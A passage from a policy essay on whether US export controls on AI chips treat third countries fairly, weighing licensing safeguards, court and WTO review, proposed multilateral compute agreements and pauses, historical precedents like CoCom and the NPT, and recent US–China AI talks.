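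The United States can also reply that the risk of diversion is real. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, with some of the chips possibly sent on to China. According to Phenomenal World, a US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. The United States needn't ignore such a route just because the local government is innocent, but if Americans gain the security and Malaysians have done nothing wrong, it seems unfair for Malaysians to bear most of the cost of closing it. Data-centre owners who earned large profits from Chinese customers have a weaker complaint, though their business was mostly lawful at the time.

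The most promising reply is that the United States can supply chips on condition that the buyer accepts safeguards, rather than either selling freely or refusing. It took this approach in the 1980s, when India wanted an American supercomputer. The Pentagon objected that India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union, and by 1987 officials had argued about the request for years, according to The Cairo Review. The Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray X-MP/14 for weather forecasting, under safeguards against other uses. It had one processor instead of the two India had wanted.

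The compromise gave Indian forecasters a useful machine and made it harder for weapons designers to use the machine. India also learned from it not to rely on American suppliers. In 1988 the Indian government set up its own supercomputing centre, which unveiled the PARAM 8000 in 1991.

Inspectors can watch one supercomputer in a weather centre much more easily than 50,000 chips in dozens of buildings. But Malaysia is an easier case than India was in another respect. American officials feared that India itself might use the Cray to design weapons, whereas they worry that Malaysia won't watch its companies closely enough. If the United States could find acceptable terms for India, it should at least try to find them for Malaysia.

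Even when the Bureau always grants a licence, applying for it takes time and money. In a discussion of satellites, *Dual-Use Export Classifications* (Green, 2025) puts the usual wait at 40 to 90 days, which is too long after a disaster, and notes that small companies struggle to pay for the application. If only the largest companies could afford the safeguards, they would face no smaller competitors.

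### Review in American courts

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) notes that the Export Control Reform Act directs the Bureau to make its rules "transparent, predictable, and timely". But the Act gives people few ways to enforce this, because it exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which usually requires American agencies to invite comments before making a rule and allows courts to strike down arbitrary decisions. As Johnson reports, the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act to issue the November 2026 rule without asking for comments first.

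Courts can still hear claims that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Changji Esquel Textile, a company in Xinjiang, claimed that the department had exceeded its powers by putting it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. A federal appeals court heard the case in 2022, but said the company had to show that the department had plainly violated a clear statutory command, and found that the company was unlikely to succeed.

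These limits affect Americans as well as foreigners, but Americans have other options:

| What they can do | American chip seller | Data-centre owner in Johor |
|---|---|---|
| Apply for a licence | Yes | For re-exports, but not for shipments from the United States |
| Ask a court whether a rule is reasonable | No | No |
| Argue that the department exceeded its powers | Yes | Yes |
| Claim constitutional rights | Yes | Usually not |
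| Vote out the lawmakers responsible | Yes, if a US citizen | No |

When the Bureau intends to refuse an application, it normally gives the applicant its reasons and a chance to answer them. The Johor owner doesn't get this when the American seller is the applicant, even if the decision ruins his business and barely affects the seller. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution, so he usually can't bring a constitutional claim, the other kind the Act leaves open.

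Elections don't necessarily make up for weak courts either. According to Kumar, a House committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 for a bill that would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for two years and require congressional approval for individual chip licences. Congress can therefore supervise the Bureau quite closely. But its members answer to American voters, who may punish them for letting a dangerous shipment through and are unlikely to notice if an honest buyer in Thailand is refused chips. Foreigners can't correct this by voting, so they have a greater need for an independent appeal.

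### Review under trade law

Foreign governments can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article XI of the GATT forbids parties to restrict exports to one another except through duties, taxes or other charges. Under Article XIII, a party may not restrict exports of a product to one country unless it restricts them similarly to all others. The tiers and the list of five countries seem to breach both articles unless an exception applies. The United States itself used Article XI to successfully challenge China's export quotas on rare earths, in a case that ended in 2014.

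Article XXI, the security exception, lets a party take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or to trade in arms and other military supplies, or be taken during war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that the exception is self-judging, meaning that once a government invokes it, no panel may question whether it applies.

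A WTO panel rejected that view in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods on their way across Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel reasoned as follows:

1. Whether there is a war or other emergency is a question of fact, which a panel can decide for itself.
2. A government may largely define its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith.
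3. Its measure must be at least plausible as a way to protect those interests.

Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine since 2014 was clearly an emergency and the restrictions were plausibly connected to it. Kumar therefore notes that the ruling leaves governments a good deal of discretion.

If Malaysia complained about the November 2026 rule, the United States couldn't point to an emergency between the two countries. It could cite its tensions with China, or argue that it was cutting off supplies on their way to the Chinese military. A licence requirement is a plausible measure for either purpose. The old 7% limit on what even an approved American company could install in any one middle-tier country would have been harder to defend. In December 2022 other panels rejected American security defences, including one for steel tariffs, because they didn't think the circumstances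 were grave enough to count as an emergency.

Winning a WTO case might not help Malaysia much. Since December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals, because the United States blocked new appointments. A losing government can therefore keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it, as the United States did after the steel cases. Even if a ruling became binding and the United States ignored it, Malaysia's main remedy would be to raise barriers against American goods, which would also hurt Malaysian buyers. The Johor owner can't bring a case because only governments can.

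In December 2022, China challenged the chip controls at the WTO by requesting consultations, the first stage of a dispute. According to Kumar, no panel had applied the GATT to controls on AI chips as of June 2026.

### What third countries could be offered

The United States could start by publishing its criteria for rating countries. For example, it might count a country as high-risk if more than 2% of the chips inspectors went to check couldn't be found, or if the country's government refused to let inspectors in. Smugglers would learn little from these criteria as long as the Bureau kept its methods of detecting shipments secret.

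It could then give each listed government its reasons, sharing the sensitive ones in confidence, and say what would get the country off the list. In July 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it was easing export controls for the United Arab Emirates, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's home page. If the Emirates earned this with better safeguards, other countries, such as Thailand, should be able to earn it the same way, but they would have no example to follow if it came from a private bargain.

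Someone other than the officials who made the decision should hear appeals. No American government is likely to let foreigners overrule it on security, and giving every affected state a veto can paralyse a system. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, where about forty states agree on common export control lists, Russia has effectively blocked new controls on emerging technologies since 2022, according to Kumar. A more realistic body would include experts from both countries and publish its findings. Washington would still make the final decision, but would have to explain why if it rejected the body's advice. This would help third countries only if American officials cared about having to defend themselves in public, but Singapore would at least have an independent finding to show investors.

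Guaranteed access would let harmless buyers keep the chips and models they depend on. The United States could revive the exemption for small buyers, promise not to cut off any hospital without a specific finding against it, and give notice before changing the rules for chips already in use. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to two models overnight in June 2026, so buyers would have more reason to trust such promises in a treaty or statute than in a press release. The Cairo Review suggests that countries pool their purchases and share research centres, which could also make safeguards cheaper because inspectors would have fewer sites to visit.

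The last element is compensation, which has a precedent in trade law. Under WTO rules, a member that temporarily limits imports to protect an industry from a sudden surge is expected to offer the exporting countries other trade benefits, because they may have done nothing unfair. By the same reasoning, the United States could pay for inspections in Malaysia, or buy back chips from owners who had lawfully installed them for customers they may no longer serve. Owners who ignored clear signs of smuggling would get nothing. The 25% charge on H200 sales could have paid for some of this while the sales lasted. If Congress thought such compensation too expensive, that would be some evidence that the restriction harms innocent countries more than the extra security benefits Americans.

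## Exclusion by a group of states that binds itself

A group of states could agree to limit their own AI development and withhold advanced chips from any state that didn't accept the same limits. American chip controls, by contrast, limit what foreigners may buy but not how much computing American companies may use.

Suppose five villages fish the same lake and the fish are running out. Four of them agree on yearly quotas and stop selling nets to the fifth until it accepts a quota too. The fifth village can complain, but its complaint is weaker than it would be against a single village that fished as much as it liked and refused to sell nets so that it could keep the biggest catch. The four are asking only for what they have accepted themselves, and the fifth can buy nets again by accepting a quota. If it kept fishing without a limit, it would also use up the fish the others had left in the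 lake.

An agreement could also remove one objection to the present controls. If Malaysia joined, the data-centre owner in Johor would need a licence from his own government, and Washington would have less reason to regulate his building.

All this depends on the terms, though. A quota of 1,000 fish that is generous to a village of fifty people is harsh to one of five hundred.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

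One proposal borrows from the way states govern nuclear energy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would set safety and security standards for the largest training runs, check that countries followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would then make access to chips depend on compliance. Belfield expects it to develop in four phases:

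1. *Registry.* Every leading AI chip gets a unique identity, and companies report each transfer. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to begin.
2. *Custody.* If a chip goes missing, the last registered holder is responsible. Inspectors audit a random sample.
3. *Hardware.* New chips must have security features, which might let a chip prove where it is or make it stop working without a valid licence.
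4. *Denial.* Parties stop exporting large quantities of these chips to any state that the agency hasn't found compliant.

Non-parties could still buy ordinary chips and small numbers of advanced ones, so the hospital in Lima would probably get its hundred chips. A state that later met the standards could ask the parties to reassess it. Belfield thinks denial would work because chips go out of date within a few years and a country can't stay at the frontier with an old stockpile.

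He worries most that a non-party might become a "compute haven", attracting AI developers by letting them avoid other countries' safety rules. He asks why the parties would sell chips to a state that undercut their security, their regulation and their competitiveness. Protecting security and regulation are good reasons to refuse. Protecting competitiveness is a good reason only if the haven wins business through laxer rules. If it wins business through cheaper electricity, the parties would be using a safety agreement to protect their own companies.

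The harder problem is who could join. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fear of espionage. He also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project, partly to gain a clear lead over rival projects. To Beijing, this arrangement would look like the existing controls backed by more countries. Belfield replies that the controls he was writing about cut China off altogether, while his agreement would offer a way out. That would be an improvement only if the agency were willing to certify a Chinese data centre that met its standards.

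### A limit on everyone's largest training runs

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. Experts would regularly revise the threshold, since better methods let developers build the same model with less computation. Chip-producing countries would cap their output and divide it among manufacturers. Exporters would need licences, and each buyer could have a ceiling on its purchases.

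The chips could enforce the limit. Each would carry an allowance of computation, and after using it up would slow down or stop until a regulator renewed the allowance. Suppose an allowance lets a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second run for a month. A training run of 10^25 operations, one of the ceilings the proposal mentions, would use about 3,900 allowances, so the regulator would have plenty of warning.

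Suppliers could deny states outside the regime software updates and chipmaking tools as well as new chips, and a regulator could refuse to renew the allowance of a chip moved to a "prohibited jurisdiction". A government deciding whether to join would want to know what makes a jurisdiction prohibited. Permitting dangerous training is a much better reason to prohibit a jurisdiction than its not having joined.

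This plan is fairer than the Secure Chips Agreement in one respect, because the leading American companies would be among the first to stop. But a pause would also let whoever has the best AI model when it starts keep their lead, and the production cap would make chips scarcer for everybody. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the cap to the production limits of OPEC, the oil producers' group, but those limits raised oil prices, so the comparison won't reassure chip buyers. Their other comparison, to US production quotas for controlled drugs, is better. The United States sets those quotas by estimating how much patients and other legitimate users need, and a chip cap could leave room for hospitals in the same way.

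### What inspectors could check

Under either plan, someone has to know where the advanced chips are and who controls them. A pause also requires knowing how many chips the factories make and how much computation went into each model, even if a developer split the work among several sites.

Ansari (2026) rates twenty mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and finds that states could begin physical inspections now. Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If 2% of the chips registered at a large data centre are missing, a random check of 150 registered chips has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Power monitoring can reveal an undeclared data centre, but it can't by itself distinguish AI training from other workloads, such as climate simulation.

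Checking a chip's location remotely should be possible soon. A trusted server would send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds would prove that the chip is within 750 kilometres of Singapore, and therefore not in Shanghai.

The tools that a pause needs most are the least mature. Nobody has built a tamper-resistant meter that counts the computation each chip performs, or a practical way to prove how a developer trained a large model. Ansari estimates that the most important mechanisms would take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy widely. Meanwhile, the methods may become less effective, because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections and chipmaking may spread to more countries. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario,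 producing countries lose their leverage by about 2032. The Secure Chips Agreement's registry and audits could therefore start well before a reliable pause is possible.

Remote off-switches raise a political problem that better engineering won't solve, because few governments want their data centres to depend on chips that Washington can turn off. A switch could require the approval of several governments, but Ansari finds that nobody has worked out the details.

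Verification also matters for fairness. The parties can tell outsiders that they are themselves bound by the same limit only if outsiders have good reason to believe it. For the United States, that would mean letting foreign inspectors into American data centres.

### CoCom and Wassenaar

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military and dual-use technology from communist countries. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an informal arrangement in which any member could veto additions to the common lists and each member enforced the lists itself. The United States often wanted more controls than its allies had agreed to. Under a 1951 law, it could withhold aid from countries that broke the controls.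 It also pressed Sweden and Switzerland, which weren't members, to apply them.

CoCom's members agreed most easily during the Korean War, when they feared a wider war. After the armistice, Western European countries wanted to trade with the East again, and CoCom shortened its lists of controlled goods in 1954, 1957 and 1958. The United States kept its own lists long, and its companies lost sales to competitors in allied countries.

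CoCom's members lost customers, but they promised only not to sell certain technology to their opponents. They kept using it to arm themselves, and the arrangement was partly meant to let them share it with one another. That kind of reciprocity gave a Soviet citizen no reason to accept the controls. CoCom also offered the Soviet Union no terms on which it could get the technology. In the late 1970s the United States relaxed its controls on China, hoping to widen the split between Beijing and Moscow, so access depended partly on whose side a country was on.

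CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it two years later. Its founding documents state that it isn't directed against any state, and Russia was among the first participants. The participants share control lists and exchange information about the sales they refuse, but each decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's sale.

Wassenaar is therefore fairer to outsiders but much weaker. New participants need the agreement of all existing ones, and China remains outside. Changes to the control lists also need consensus, so Russia can block new controls. An AI agreement that included China and decided everything by consensus would have the same weakness. Like CoCom, Wassenaar governs what states sell and leaves them free to use the technology themselves, so neither is a precedent for states that limit their own development.

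### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 comes closer, because it restricts what states may have as well as what they may sell. It divides states into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and the treaty doesn't require them to give up their weapons by any date. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every party promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

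Any state can join the treaty, whatever its alliances, and nearly all have. A party may sell nuclear material for peaceful use even to a non-nuclear state that hasn't joined, as long as the IAEA can check what happens to the material. The Secure Chips Agreement would be stricter, since the agency would have to approve a country's whole system for regulating frontier AI before that country could buy many chips.

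Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, defended the inequality of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in a 1985 article, *NPT: The Logic of Inequality*. He argued that equality isn't worth having if it makes nuclear war more likely. In his view, a state without nuclear weapons can reasonably accept the inequality because it may be safer if a few others have them than if every state does. But he thought this placed special obligations on the nuclear states, including a duty to reduce the risk that anyone would use the weapons.

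India never joined the treaty. In 1998, after India tested several nuclear weapons, Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, published the essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He objected that the parties had extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995 and so made the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent. If nuclear deterrence keeps Western countries safe, he asked, why wouldn't it do the same for India? The question was particularly relevant to India because neighbouring China had tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear state under the treaty.

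Nye seems right that fifty nuclear powers would be more dangerous than five. But his argument is about the world as a whole, and India could answer that its own position was worse than average. The argument also weakens the longer the nuclear states put off disarmament. They have cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has given up its weapons.

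The promise of peaceful nuclear technology also has a mixed record. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate what they would sell. According to Gallagher and colleagues, some members then refused sales to countries that were complying with their IAEA obligations, because they doubted those countries' intentions. In 2008 the group exempted India from one of its main rules, although India still hadn't joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

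An AI agreement could avoid two classes of state by applying the same training limit to everyone. If the leading countries exempted their own military projects, however, the charge of apartheid would return, and Nye's reply would be harder to make. Even a careful country may lose control of a very powerful model, and this is most likely to happen in the countries that build the most powerful ones. Exempting those countries would leave the others exposed to that risk.

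### What parties may impose on non-parties

A treaty can't normally create duties for a state that hasn't consented to it. The Secure Chips Agreement would respect this rule because it would deny non-parties the chips without imposing any duty on them. But non-parties would still lose trade, and the parties can't justify that loss to the university in Wuhan by saying that they all agreed to it. CoCom's members had also all agreed to their controls. The justification has to rest on what would happen if the parties supplied the non-party.

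A compute haven gives them such a reason. It benefits from the safety that other states' restraint provides, and makes money by undoing that safety. The haven might reply that it never asked for their restraint. Robert Nozick argued similarly that if your neighbours take turns entertaining the street over a loudspeaker, you aren't obliged to give up a day to run a broadcast, even if you enjoyed theirs. The parties can accept Nozick's point, since they are only refusing to supply the equipment the haven would use to defeat their efforts, not asking it to repay them.

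That reply doesn't work against a country that trains nothing dangerous but stays out, perhaps because it can't afford the paperwork. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a good rule for this case. Its parties restrict trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with non-parties, but they may exempt a non-party that they find is keeping to the limits anyway. Without the same exemption, an AI agreement would partly be punishing countries for not signing, rather than just protecting its limits. The Montreal Protocol also gave poorer countries ten extra years to meet most of the early limits, which is one way to set limits that suit countries in different circumstances.

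As hospitals and power companies come to rely on AI, losing access to new chips might do so much damage that no government could risk staying out of the group. The offer to join could still be fair. A patient who will die without an operation can still consent to it, though her consent would count for much less if the surgeon had caused the illness in order to sell the cure, or if he demanded her house as payment.

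So the strength of a country's need for the chips doesn't settle whether the offer is fair. The parties would be acting like the bad surgeon if they encouraged a country to depend on their chips and then threatened to cut it off, or if they used its need to get something unrelated, such as a military base. Terms that concern only dangerous training are easier to defend. Even then, the parties should keep supplying what a refusing country's hospitals need, because its people didn't make the decision.

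### Who sets the terms

Twelve countries negotiated the founding of the IAEA in the 1950s. According to Gallagher and colleagues, they included countries that could provide nuclear assistance and others that wanted it, such as India, Brazil and Czechoslovakia. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and any of the five nuclear states can block an amendment to it. France and China objected to the treaty's division of countries into nuclear and non-nuclear states and did not join until the 1990s, even though both were in the favoured nuclear group.

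The Secure Chips Agreement would need the active participation of only a few producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. This makes it easier to start, but countries that only buy chips would have to accept the terms as written. Belfield admits that critics may call the agreement arrogant and unfair, as they have called the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Publishing the terms lets outsiders know what they must do, but the terms could still be unreasonable.

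Buyers could have seats on the body that sets the limits. Seats matter even more for a pause, because the threshold will keep changing, and a country that joined under one limit could soon be held to a much lower one. Admission rules matter too, because if joining requires every member's approval, any member can keep out a rival, as China has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016. Membership is meaningfully open only if any country that passes a published test gets in.

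### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, held their first AI dialogue under their current governments in September 2026, even though President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, he called for safeguards and Trump resisted them (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*).

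Two days later both governments had published nearly identical commitments, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another meeting due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would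 work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each target or that she approves a list of hundreds with one click.

These commitments don't limit the models either country may train, provide for inspections, or cover chips. The American rule on remote access took effect the day the leaders met in Shenzhen, and it gives China no exemption in return for safety measures. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the dialogue's relationship to chip export controls among the questions the two sides still have to address, along with open-source models and China's access to American models.

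The choice of negotiators is another. At an earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent mainly technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. An agreement to exchange chips for restraint would need both engineers, to say what inspectors can check, and politicians, to decide what they will give up. Until they do, nobody can say what China's government would have to accept for the university in Wuhan to get its 800 chips.
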